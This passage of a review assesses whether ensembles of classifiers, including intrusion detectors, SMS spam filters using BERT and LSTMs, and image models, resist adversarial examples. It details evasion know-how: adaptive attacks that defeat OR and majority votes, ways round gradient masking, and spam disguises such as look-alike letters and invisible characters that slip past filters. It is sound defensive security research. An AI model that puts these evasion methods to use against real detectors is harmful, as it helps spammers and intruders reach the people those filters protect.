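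The random forest did worse than a single tree at about the same false-positive rate, so bagging and random feature selection gave no protection against these records. XGBoost did better than the single tree, but it also used much shallower trees, so boosting may not be the reason. CatBoost, another boosted model with shallow trees, did no better than the single tree.

Alatawi then combined nine of the models that had been most accurate on unmodified traffic. Majority voting let through 60% of the manipulated records, averaging the members' scores let through 55%, and stacking let through 52%. On their own, the nine members let through about 55% on average, so the combinations were roughly as robust as a typical member and much less robust than the best one.

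The majority vote let through 98% of the PGD records, which is not very surprising given the choice of members. Seven of the nine were decision trees or ensembles of trees, and an eighth was the substitute network that the records had been made to fool. Six of the nine misclassified the manipulated records more than half the time, and a majority vote tends to do worse than its members when most of them are wrong that often.

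The average attack success rate across all 15 undefended models is 56%. Alatawi gives this number in the text but 41% in the abstract, without explaining the difference. The published detection rates fit the 56%.

### How much the adversarially trained ensemble proves

Adversarial training had a much larger effect than combining models. Alatawi retrained the individual models with manipulated records under a third label, as Debicha and colleagues had done, and the attacks' average success rate fell to 25%. Alatawi then used bagging and boosting to build a new ensemble from LightGBM, the best of the retrained models, which let through only 3% of the manipulated records.

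Most of this success was probably already present in the retrained LightGBM model. Alatawi scores each defence with a "Robustness Index", which combines balanced accuracy, the attack success rate and the F1 score, a measure that is high only if a model has both few missed attacks and few false alarms:

index = (balanced accuracy + F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3.

Retrained LightGBM scored 0.95 on the index, and the ensemble made from it scored 0.98. Since balanced accuracy and F1 cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.95 means that at most about 16% of attacks succeeded against LightGBM. The added layer of bagging and boosting therefore lowered the attack success rate by at most about 13 percentage points, and retraining and the choice of LightGBM account for the rest of the fall from 56%. LightGBM is itself a boosted ensemble, so the comparison doesn't show how well a retrained neural network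 or single tree would have done.

The 3% is also an average over eight attacks. Seven never succeeded against the ensemble, and the eighth, ZOO, succeeded 27% of the time. ZOO estimates a model's gradient by querying the model repeatedly and observing how its output changes. An attacker who knew this weakness would use ZOO every time, so 27% is a better estimate of the risk than 3%, even if the attacker could use only these eight attacks.

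Alatawi trained the ensemble on the same eight attacks used in the test, all computed on the same substitute model, so the training data contained about 100,000 examples of each attack's typical output. A second model, trained to identify which attack produced each manipulated record, was right 97% of the time and almost never wrong about FGSM, PGD, DeepFool or ZOO. These consistent traces suggest that the ensemble could have learned to recognise the software that made the records without getting better at recognising malicious traffic in general.

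A stronger test would leave some attack methods out of training. Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested an adversarially trained intrusion detector this way, using both attacks the ensemble had seen and attacks it had not. Such a test would still use transfer attacks. Alatawi acknowledges that the results hold only for the attacks tested, and the experiment included no new records computed against the finished ensemble.

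### Where the gains in other proposals come from

Three other proposals from 2026 add further defences to an ensemble. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) stack seven classifiers and add an autoencoder trained on normal traffic. If the stack labels a record benign, the autoencoder checks it and raises an alarm if it reconstructs the record badly, so either layer can raise an alarm. They also train the stack on records made with FGSM and a GAN.

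Soltani and colleagues measured the detection rate with and without the autoencoder and adversarial training. On NSL-KDD, the stack alone detected 72.4% of malicious records. Adding only the autoencoder raised this to 77.8%, and adding only adversarial training raised it to 90.3%. The complete system reached 93.0%. On UNSW-NB15, another collection of staged network attacks, adversarial training raised the stack's detection rate from 86.1% to 99.8%, and the autoencoder added about 0.2 points whether or not adversarial training was used. Most of the gain therefore came from adversarial training. They did not give any single model the same adversarial training, so the contribution of stacking remains unknown.

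Even with this advantage, the system did not always score highest. On UNSW-NB15 with both kinds of manipulated records, its F1 score was 78.6%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the seven members of the stack, scored 82.9% without adversarial training.

The high detection rate on UNSW-NB15 also came with many false alarms. Soltani and colleagues report that the system detected about 99% of unmodified attacks but labelled only 77.7% of unmodified records correctly. Since it missed so few attacks, nearly all of its errors must have been false alarms, which made up more than a fifth of all the records in the test. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, where malicious records are extremely rare, almost every alarm from such a detector would be false.

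*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) uses disagreement among six models as a warning sign. It also measures how uncertain the combined prediction is and how far the record lies from normal traffic. It uses this distance to estimate the likely kind of manipulation and gives more weight to the models that were most accurate against that kind. The table compares its accuracy on a data set from 2018 with that of a plain vote of the same six models and that of a vote after adversarial training with PGD.

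| Test records | Plain vote | Vote after adversarial training | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attacks (average of five) | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Random noise | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| Constant offset | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| Unmodified | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |

The advantage of AMDS comes almost entirely from the test with random noise. It came from changing the members' weights, not from adversarial training or voting itself, since the plain vote used the same members. Olukola and Rahimi learned those weights from the same types of manipulation they used in the test. On unmodified records, AMDS made about twice as many mistakes as the plain vote. On UNSW-NB15, it had no advantage in accuracy.

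Olukola and Rahimi list XGBoost as their best single model and as a baseline, but they give no results for it, so readers can't tell whether even the plain vote was better than its best member.

They also went beyond replayed records with two adaptive attacks, which searched for records that AMDS would misclassify without flagging them as suspicious. The stronger attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, but this is little evidence of how well the defence works. Neither attack lowered the suspicion score, and the plain vote, which had no special defence, was slightly more accurate than AMDS against the stronger attack (95.8% versus 94.4%).

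### A detector that misses a whole class

*SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) puts two filters in front of a majority vote of six models. The first, an isolation forest, finds records that are easy to separate from the rest and labels them malicious. The second, a median filter, smooths the remaining records before the vote. The system uses no adversarial training, so any gain would have to come from the filters or the vote.

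Zaman and Shahzad tested the system with adversarial records made with FGSM on a neural network and with ZOO on a random forest. On the CIC-IDS-2017 data, the system was 84.5% accurate and the undefended network 72.0%. The difference is 12.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 17.4%, but they report it as 17.4 percentage points. Two undefended single models were more accurate than the system: a support vector machine (86.5%) and logistic regression (86.0%).

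Accuracy is a poor measure here. The published accuracy, precision and F1 scores are all consistent with a test set of only 200 records, 173 of one class and 27 of the other, and they are enough to calculate how many records of the rarer class each model classified correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct in the rarer class, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 86.5% | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 86.0% | 0 |
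| Complete system | 84.5% | 0 |
| Majority vote alone | 83.0% | 1 |
| Random forest | 79.5% | 6 |
| Neural network | 72.0% | 11 |

The support vector machine gave all 200 records the same label, which was enough for the highest accuracy. The complete system misclassified all 27 records of the rarer class, so it either missed every attack or flagged every benign record. The neural network was the best at telling the classes apart, although it had the lowest accuracy in the table. The results therefore give no reason to prefer the ensemble to any of its members.

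### Records that no traffic could produce

In all of these experiments, the manipulation changed numbers in a record, not packets on a network. Alatawi says so and describes the test as a test of feature-level robustness. FGSM can make related features, such as total bytes and average packet size, inconsistent with one another. It can also change features that depend on the victim's replies, which the attacker may not control.

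Soltani and colleagues come closest to a realistic attack. They sort the features into mutable and immutable, following Alhajjar and colleagues, and change only the mutable ones. This preserves the features that an attacker cannot change without breaking the attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the changed values are consistent with one another or that anyone could send traffic with those values.

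The random noise in Olukola and Rahimi's test is harder to justify because it can easily produce a fractional number of packets or a negative duration. It adds a different random amount to every feature, typically about 5% of that feature's usual spread. The plain vote was about 96% accurate on FGSM records but only 54.5% on the noisy records, possibly because the models relied on features with a few exact values, such as zero, which any noise would disturb. Most of AMDS's advantage comes from this test, so the advantage may disappear with real traffic.

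Zaman and Shahzad first compress each record into at most 50 new features, each of which mixes many of the original ones. Changing one compressed feature therefore changes many properties of the connection at once, and the resulting combination may not match any real connection. Their median filter replaces each feature with the middle value of itself and its two neighbours. This suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but adjacent columns in a traffic record can measure unrelated things.

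Test records with impossible values can make a defence look better than it is. A model trained to label records as adversarial may do so simply by detecting a packet count of 12.3. An attacker who sends real packets can't produce that value, so the model would lose the clue it relied on in the test.

### What replayed attacks can show

A replayed attack is most informative when it succeeds. In Alatawi's test, the records came from an attacker who had targeted only one network in the ensemble, yet 98% of the PGD records got past the majority vote. An attacker who also took the other members into account could use the same records, and so would do at least as well under the same limits on the changes. The result is strong evidence against that ensemble, though there is doubt about whether the records could be real traffic.

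A failed attack is much harder to interpret. A low success rate may mean that the ensemble is robust, or only that the substitute was too different from it. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) gives weak transfer between neural networks and tree models as a reason why existing black-box attacks often fail. The usual experiment has this mismatch, with a neural network as the substitute and an ensemble mostly of trees as the target. A real attacker who suspected that the target used boosted trees could train boosted trees as the substitute. Experimenters could do the same with little extra work, and count a malicious record as a success for the attacker if any of the resulting versions gets through.

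The thesis *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) computed adversarial records on the ensemble itself, a vote of three intrusion detection models. Combining the models lowered the attack success rate by an average of 17.12% in one setting and 9.02% in another. In the second setting, the success rate was close to zero for nine types of malicious traffic, including several kinds of denial-of-service attack and password guessing, so other types must have got through much more often. The thesis also found a small set of manipulated records that could get past all three models.

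## Spam filter tests with disguised messages

Spam is easier to alter realistically than network records, because an experimenter can write the altered message and send it. People can still read "P1lls", for example. Experiments on spam filters therefore avoid one of the main doubts about the intrusion tests, which is that a record with an altered packet average may describe traffic that cannot exist.

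### SpamAssassin and weighted word lists

SpamAssassin adds up the scores of tests that range, according to Biggio and colleagues, from simple keyword checks to complete text classifiers, so the filter already combines many detectors. The intrusion detector Snort also runs a set of tests but applies the OR rule, so a single match raises an alarm. Both designs let engineers add a test when attackers adopt a new trick and delete the test when they abandon it.

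In 2009, Biggio and colleagues found some evidence that an ensemble using the OR rule can be more robust than a single classifier. A year later, they called this evidence limited, because combining yes-or-no outputs with OR is not a standard way to build an ensemble. They also wrote that some of their earlier work had reached no clear conclusions because it used a mathematical model with unrealistic assumptions.

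In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) applied two standard methods, bagging and random subspaces, to several kinds of spam filter that add up feature weights. They tested whether the methods made the weights more even and the filters more robust. Filters with more even weights were usually more robust, but not always, so an engineer can't assume that either method will protect a particular filter.

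Later research on support vector machines also gave mixed results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) cites one study in which ensembles of these models were harder to evade than a single model, and another in which they were not necessarily harder to evade under realistic conditions. One possible reason is that an attacker may need very little training data to closely imitate an ordinary ensemble.

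The paper proposes choosing a few ensemble members at random for each decision, and reports significantly better robustness for spam, malware and handwritten digits. But each member uses all the features of the previous member plus one more, so every member uses the first feature selected. A spammer who can change that feature can therefore alter the input to whichever members the filter picks.

### Nine ways to disguise a text message

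In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on text messages. They used a collection of about 67,000 messages from 2012 to 2024 and set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages for testing. They then disguised several hundred of the spam messages in nine ways.

| Change | Example or effect |
|---|---|
| Space inside a word | "pi lls" |
| Deleted letter | "pils" |
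| Swapped letters | "plils" |
| Inserted letter | "pixlls" |
| Similar symbol | "p1lls" |
| Related word | "tablets" |
| Invisible character | The word looks the same but contains an extra code |
| Look-alike letter | A Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin "a" |
| Reordering | Hidden codes make the phone display letters in a different order from the stored one |

The first six changes applied only to words on a list of 500 common spam keywords. Salman and colleagues altered at most one character per keyword and left links, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged, so that the spam would still work.

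They also checked whether the last three changes survive delivery by sending ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact by SMS and by RCS, its internet-based successor. Reordering failed because the sending app corrupted the hidden codes it relies on. That leaves eight changes a spammer could use, although the check involved only one SIM card in one country.

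Salman and colleagues describe their sample of disguised messages as 300 messages drawn at random from the test spam, but many of their percentages fit a sample of 392 instead. Their random forest caught 86.5% of the spam in the full test set but only 61.7% of the sample before the messages were disguised, a gap far too large to be due to chance. It is therefore safer to compare filters on the same disguised messages than to compare those results with results from the full test set.

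### Phone apps, online services and open models

Salman and colleagues tested three phone apps by sending messages from a new SIM card with no history, so the apps had to classify the messages by their text rather than the sender's reputation.

| App | Legitimate messages flagged | Undisguised spam caught | With spaces | With invisible characters | With look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
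| Mezo | 4.1% | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 7.9% | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 13.0% | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

Mezo was clearly the best app on ordinary messages, but it lost this advantage when the spam contained extra spaces or invisible characters. All three apps missed more than half of the messages with look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues notified the developers six months before publication and received no reply.

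Salman and colleagues tested three online services built for email or general text, and all three did badly even on undisguised messages. SpamHunter caught 14.6% of the spam and OOPSpam 31.3%. Plino caught 83.4% but also flagged 65.0% of the legitimate messages. Salman and colleagues give no results for these services on disguised spam.

The researchers also downloaded 33 free spam models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and got 11 of them to run. Seven of these were more than 80% accurate on undisguised messages. When spam was disguised with look-alike letters, the seven caught between 17.6% and 70.9% of it. The model that caught 70.9% had missed about a quarter of the undisguised spam, so ranking the models by their accuracy on undisguised messages would have placed it low.

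### Three models and three voting rules

Salman and colleagues then trained seven filters of their own. Three of them (a support vector machine, a random forest and LightGBM) work from a list of known words. All three caught less than 20% of the spam after each of the nine changes, probably because disguised words are not on the list. The random forest and LightGBM are ensembles of trees, but this gave them little or no advantage over the support vector machine.

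BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of general text and then adapted to a particular task, was the most accurate of the seven. It caught 94% to 97% of the disguised spam for seven of the eight changes that survive delivery, but only 41.3% when the spam used look-alike letters.

To fill such gaps, Salman and colleagues combined BERT with two other neural models, fastText and an LSTM. They relied on earlier findings that a disguised text which fools one model may not fool another, particularly if they split text into units differently. BERT uses pieces of words and fastText also uses short runs of letters. The LSTM, which reads a message in order, uses whole words and replaces each unfamiliar one with the same marker.

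They compared three voting rules, which they call minority, majority and consensus. Their minority rule labels a message spam if at least one model does, so it is the OR rule, and consensus is the AND rule. The table shows how much of the spam with look-alike letters each combination caught.

| Number of models | OR rule | Majority rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.4% | 45.4% | 18.4% |
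| 5 | 85.0% | 31.6% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 85.0% | 17.6% | 2.0% |

The OR rule with three models caught twice as much spam as BERT, but only 11 percentage points more than its best member, the LSTM, which caught 72.4% alone. The LSTM may have learned that messages full of unfamiliar words tend to be spam. That can't fully explain its result, because another of the seven models, a convolutional network, receives the same marker for unfamiliar words and caught only 32.1%.

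The three models' weaknesses partly overlap. If the models had missed messages independently, about 11% of the messages with look-alike letters would have got past all three, but 16.6% did. Adding four more models reduced this to 15.0%. The seven filters were quite different, but they shared a weakness that let the remaining spam through.

Majority voting usually caught less of the disguised spam than BERT alone. A vote of three models caught slightly more look-alikes than BERT but less spam after every other change. It caught 80.1% of the messages with spaces inside words, compared with BERT's 94.1%. The vote got worse as the ensemble grew because four of the seven models caught fewer than half of the messages after every kind of change. This matches the voting calculation, in which adding members that an attack usually fools makes the majority easier to fool.

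The models from Hugging Face showed the same pattern. All seven together caught 83.4% of the look-alikes under the OR rule, 24.7% under the majority rule and 7.9% under the AND rule.

### The price in false alarms

Under the OR rule, the three-model ensemble flagged 2.86% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.30% for BERT alone. The rate rose to 11.26% with five models and 11.36% with seven. Going from three models to seven nearly quadrupled the false alarms but raised the share of look-alikes caught by only 1.6 percentage points. If 5% of messages are spam, about 65% of the messages flagged by the three-model ensemble would be spam, compared with 32% for the seven-model ensemble.

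Nearly all of the smaller ensemble's false alarms seem to come from the LSTM, which flagged 2.90% of legitimate messages on its own. An OR rule can't flag fewer messages than one of its members, so the ensemble's lower figure must come from a slightly different run. At roughly equal false-positive rates, the ensemble caught 11 percentage points more of the look-alikes than the LSTM. Salman and colleagues did not test BERT at a threshold low enough to flag about 2.9% of legitimate messages, which would have shown how much of the ensemble's advantage over BERT comes from flagging messages more readily.

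Separately, the seven models flagged between 0.28% and 2.90% of legitimate messages, and these rates add up to 6.38%. An OR rule can't flag more than that total, so the 11.36% given for the seven-model ensemble can't describe the same models on the same messages. The ensemble's true false positive rate is uncertain, but its small gain in detection makes it a poor choice whether the rate is 6.38% or 11.36%.

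A single model can cause most of an ensemble's false positives. When Salman and colleagues enlarged their ensemble of Hugging Face models from three to five, its false-positive rate rose from 0.82% to 13.80%. One model, ngadou_bert, flags 13.02% of legitimate messages on its own. The model that caught 70.9% of the look-alikes flags only 0.52%. Adding just that model to the original three would have kept the false-positive rate at or below 1.34% and raised detection of look-alikes from 45.2% to at least 70.9%. Engineers who want a robust ensemble should therefore choose its members by testing them on both disguised spam and ordinary messages.

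Salman and colleagues recommend the majority or AND rule for bank alerts and one-time passwords, where blocking a legitimate message does the most harm. They report no measured false-positive rates for either rule, but the individual models' rates set an upper limit. A majority needs two of the three models to flag a message, so at least one must be BERT or fastText, which together flag at most 0.64% of legitimate messages. That rate is low, but BERT alone flags 0.30% and catches more spam than the vote for every type of change except look-alikes, so there is little reason to prefer the vote.

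### Training on disguised messages

Adversarial training worked better than voting when the training data included the change the spammer used. Salman and colleagues added disguised copies of some of the spam, covering all nine changes, to BERT's training data. The retrained BERT caught 99.5% of the look-alikes and flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages.

They also trained a second version of BERT on only two changes, inserted letters and invisible characters. It was at most 2.3 percentage points behind the fully trained version on the other visible changes. It caught 79.7% of the look-alikes, nearly twice as many as the original BERT, without having seen any in training. Replacing the original BERT with this version in the three-model ensemble raised detection under the OR rule to 88.6%.

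The last column of the table is calculated from the filters' results on ordinary messages.

| Filter | Look-alikes caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Alarms that are real if 5% of messages are spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.3% | 0.30% | 95% |
| LSTM | 72.4% | 2.90% | 63% |
| Three models, OR rule | 83.4% | 2.86% | 65% |
| The same, with BERT trained on two changes | 88.6% | 2.94% | 64% |
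| BERT trained on all nine changes | 99.5% | 0.82% | 86% |

The fully trained BERT caught more look-alikes than the best ensemble and raised less than a third as many false alarms. It would also catch more messages from a spammer who knew these results and used the disguise each filter caught least often. The fully trained BERT's lowest detection rate was 94.6%, for invisible characters, and the ensemble's was 88.6%, for look-alikes.

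The ensemble is most useful against changes missing from the training data. Adding fastText and the LSTM to the original BERT raised the detection rate by 42 percentage points for look-alikes, and by at most three points for the other changes that survive delivery. A defender who can't predict the next trick may accept some false alarms in return for this protection, and can retrain once the trick is known.

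The published figures conflict, so it is less clear how much the ensemble adds to the partly trained BERT. If BERT caught 79.7% of the look-alikes and the LSTM 72.4%, the two must have caught at least 52.1% in common. A majority vote would have flagged all of those, but Salman and colleagues report 48.6% for it. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different messages, so the apparent gain of nine points, from 79.7% to 88.6%, is unreliable.

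The 99.5% is also in some doubt because Salman and colleagues state in one place that they took the messages for adversarial training from the test set, and in another that they came from the training set. If they used test messages, BERT may have been trained on some of the spam it was tested on, which would inflate its result.

A simpler defence could replace Cyrillic look-alikes with the matching Latin letters before the message reaches an English-language filter, which might make both methods unnecessary for these characters. Pierazzi and colleagues think a realistic attack should have to survive this kind of clean-up. Salman and colleagues did not test a filter with this defence, though they suggest studying whether phone networks already alter these characters in transit.

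None of the disguised messages was optimised against the ensemble, and each contained only one kind of change. A real spammer could combine look-alikes with spaces or keep trying variants until one got past every member. The results therefore measure the ensemble's resistance to standard tricks, and a spammer who targeted it would probably do better.

### Rumours and hate speech

Social media moderators face a similar problem when users reword harmful posts to get them past a filter. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, combined BERT with four related language models. They also had a large language model rephrase each post several times, and averaged the detectors' scores over all the versions. Rephrasing may remove a disguise that fools a detector in the original post.

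The tests used 6,425 tweets about news events, some of them rumours, and four attacks that ranged from misspellings to complete rewording. The attacker was assumed to know the details of the detector. The strongest attack alters the words that most influence a model's prediction. It succeeded 75.0% of the time against plain BERT, 31.9% against BERT with rephrasing, and 19.7% when all five models judged the rephrased posts. Rephrasing therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but using five models instead of one also reduced successful attacks by more than a third.

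In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues trained their complete system on three of the attacks and held back the fourth. They also tested versions with the same rephrasing but only one of the five models. Comparing these versions with the complete system shows what the ensemble adds against familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

| Attack success rate | Best single model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
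| Attacks used in training | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Attack held back from training | 23.1% | 13.2% |

The ensemble reduced the success rate by three percentage points for familiar attacks and by ten for the unfamiliar one. This agrees with the results for text messages, where voting helped most against look-alikes that were not in BERT's training data. How the system weighted its members mattered much less. With fixed weights, 14.8% of the unfamiliar attacks succeeded, only 1.6 points more than with the elaborate method Chai and colleagues designed. But they did not compare the detectors at equal false-positive rates, so part of the ensemble's advantage could come from a different balance between missed posts and false alarms.

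Chai and colleagues also warn that advanced transfer attacks can fool several members of an ensemble at once. They cite a 2020 study by Jin and colleagues for this and did not test it themselves. In that study, texts altered to fool one neural network also fooled others of different designs. An attacker may therefore not need access to every member of an ensemble to find a wording that gets past most of them.

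## Tests with attackers who target the ensemble itself

In most tests so far, the experimenter computed the attack on a single model or chose it in advance. An attacker who knows that a detector is an ensemble can instead search for inputs that fool the combined decision. Ensembles usually do much worse against this kind of search, although how much worse depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to change.

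### How an attacker adapts

An attacker who knows every member of an averaging ensemble can follow the gradient of the average score. A vote changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attacker uses the members' scores instead. Under the OR rule, an input passes only if the highest member score is below the threshold. For example, three detectors with a threshold of 0.5 might give a file scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The attacker repeatedly lowers whichever score is highest until all three are below 0.5. Under the majority rule, only two scores must fall below 0.5, so the attacker can pick the two detectors that are easiest to fool.

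Some defences include a step that hides the gradient, such as rounding the input or adding random noise. The attacker can compute the attack on a copy of the model without the rounding and then use the result against the original. Against noise, the attacker can run the model many times and follow the average gradient.

Attackers who cannot see the model's internals, or who face decision trees, can search by sending queries. ZOO, which estimates a gradient from the model's scores, often fails against a tree because a small change to the input may not cross any cut-off. The Boundary attack needs only labels. It starts from an input that the detector accepts as benign and moves it towards the malicious one, keeping only the steps that the detector still accepts. HopSkipJump is faster because it tests points near the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces. Both methods work on any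 ensemble without modification because they need only its combined decision.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For each image, their attack looked for an altered version that minimised

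(distance from the original)² + c × penalty,

where the penalty is high as long as the defence works and c sets the balance between the two aims.

One of the combinations, feature squeezing, runs a network on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It raises an alarm if the three predictions differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at distinguishing altered digits from ordinary ones, in tests against attacks that took no account of the defence. The attack by He and colleagues succeeded on every image. The table shows the average distance between the altered images and the originals.

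| Defence | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with an alarm for disagreement | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On the digits, the combination required 23% more change than the stronger of its two parts. On the photographs, it required less change than that part alone. This is odd, because an image that gets past the combination must nearly always still be misclassified after its colours are reduced. The search probably missed the smallest changes that would have worked against that part, so the measured changes are upper limits on what an attacker needs. The altered photographs had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for genuine ones.

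The combination roughly tripled the change an attacker had to make compared with no defence. He et al. give this little weight because the changes were still too small for people to notice. In malware detection, the attacker's main concern is whether the program still works, so a threefold increase might matter more or not at all, depending on the features the detector uses.

They next attacked a group of 21 networks, one trained on all ten digits and 20 specialists that each distinguish only some of them. The designers had assumed that nobody could fool all the relevant specialists at once. He and colleagues added up the penalties for all of them and, for every image, got the relevant networks to agree on a wrong digit chosen at random. This required changing the images 81% more than fooling a single network did.

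Finally, they used the OR rule to combine three detectors of altered images, built by different research teams. The change an attacker had to make rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Images made to get past either of two detectors also got past the third more than 90% of the time, but images made for the third got past the others only about 20% of the time.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences are too few. It proposes an ensemble of many networks, each trained on images transformed in a different way, and argues that their strengths complement one another. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, published later that year, describes adaptive attacks on a transformation-based ensemble and concludes that such a defence cannot provide the expected robustness.

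### Training members to differ

Other researchers trained the members together so that one attack would not fool them all. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes "adaptive diversity promoting" (ADP), which adds a reward to the training loss for diverse predictions about the wrong labels. For example, all the networks may label a picture "cat", while one ranks "dog" second and another ranks "ship" second. A change to the picture that pushes the first network towards "dog" may then not push the second the same way.

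ADP's designers tested it against several white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that it was not robust. They describe their attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which they circumvented 13 defences. They warn that if a defence changes the training loss, the attacker should also reconsider the attack loss. The usual loss is hard to optimise when a network's internal scores for the different labels are far apart.

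They then attacked a second ensemble, which is based on error-correcting codes. Each label has its own string of ones and zeros, and each member predicts one digit of the string. Suppose "cat" is 000000 and "dog" is 000111. If one member makes a mistake on a cat and the ensemble outputs 000001, the nearest valid string is still "cat". An attacker would have to fool at least two of the last three members to get the answer "dog". *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) notes that the attack by Tramèr and colleagues worked on this ensemble too. It reports better results with a revised network design, and also combines the codes with adversarial training, which the best defences rely on.

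Neither idea carries over easily to a detector with only two labels. Each input has only one wrong label, so ADP's members cannot differ in how they rank the wrong labels. With two code strings, every member has to separate benign from malicious, and choosing the nearest string is the same as taking a majority vote.

Two other methods do not depend on the number of labels. GAL trains networks to have gradients that point in different directions, and DVERGE trains each network on correctly labelled images altered to mislead the other members. Shu and colleagues report in *Omni* (2020) that GAL was effective against transfer attacks. But in Yang and colleagues' white-box tests of TRS, different gradients gave no protection unless the networks were also smooth. DVERGE makes each member resist attacks aimed at the others, but a single change could still fool several members, like those Dbouk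 and Shanbhag found.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that builds an ensemble from a single network in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It feeds the network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added, and takes predictions from several of the network's layers as well as the last. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, which stops one very confident layer from dominating. It then makes a similar adjustment for each label across the layers and uses the label's third-highest score instead of its average.

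The defence seemed promising because it resisted AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, without any adversarial training. When its designers altered a blank image until the network classified it as a cat, the result also had recognisable cat-like features, as often happens with robust networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and attacked it again. They first checked whether AutoAttack was strong enough by modifying the network so that some small change to each image would cause a misclassification. The original evaluation found such a change only 60% of the time.

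The noise and CrossMax obscured the gradient, so Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed the attack on that version and used the resulting images against the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many runs to cancel out the noise. The table shows how many of 100 test images the defence classified correctly as they improved the attack, which could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

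| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. Transferring the attack from a simpler version of the ensemble made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, which suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from a combination rule that made adversarial examples hard to find.

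The first version of this re-evaluation contained an error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) pointed out in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the changes could therefore reach 160 instead of 8. Fort maintained that the defence kept some robustness against attacks within the limit. The corrected results in the table show that it kept little. They do not cover the larger, adversarially trained models for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported the best results, because the two never released them.

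### Query attacks on security detectors

Tests on security data give much less consistent results. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras ran five query attacks against three neural networks combined under the OR rule. The experiment also appears in the thesis *Deep Neural Mobile Networking*.

The ensemble did well when it only had to separate benign from malicious traffic. The Boundary attack succeeded 20.1% of the time against one of the networks alone and 8.0% of the time against all three. The most successful of the five attacks got 13.9% of the records through. However, each of the five attacks got through more than half of the time when the records were of infiltration, in which an intruder operates from inside the network. An attacker who can choose the type of intrusion would therefore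 succeed much more often than the average. Part of the improvement must also come from the OR rule, which flags more traffic than a single network does. The ensemble's false-positive rate is about 0.7%, calculated from the published precision and recall.

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, ran a larger comparison with 12 detectors, 15 attacks and five data sets of network traffic, malware and Twitter spam. They recalculated dependent features after each change to keep the records consistent. The table shows attack success rates for some of their detectors on CICIDS2017. The last column gives the highest rate among the 12 basic attacks.

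| Detector | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.4% | 39.8% | 98.4% |
| Neural network | 2.3% | 76.6% | 99.5% |
| Single decision tree | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | 13.7% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| XGBoost | 22.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Ensemble of trees | 50.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 39.2% | 65.6% | 98.5% |
| Mixed ensemble | 49.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

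In the last column, even the most robust detector, the mixed ensemble, let through 96.6% of the manipulated records, only about one percentage point fewer than XGBoost alone. Testing only ZOO would be misleading, because comparing the ensemble of trees with a single tree would suggest that combining models halves the danger, while comparing it with XGBoost would suggest that combining models increases it.

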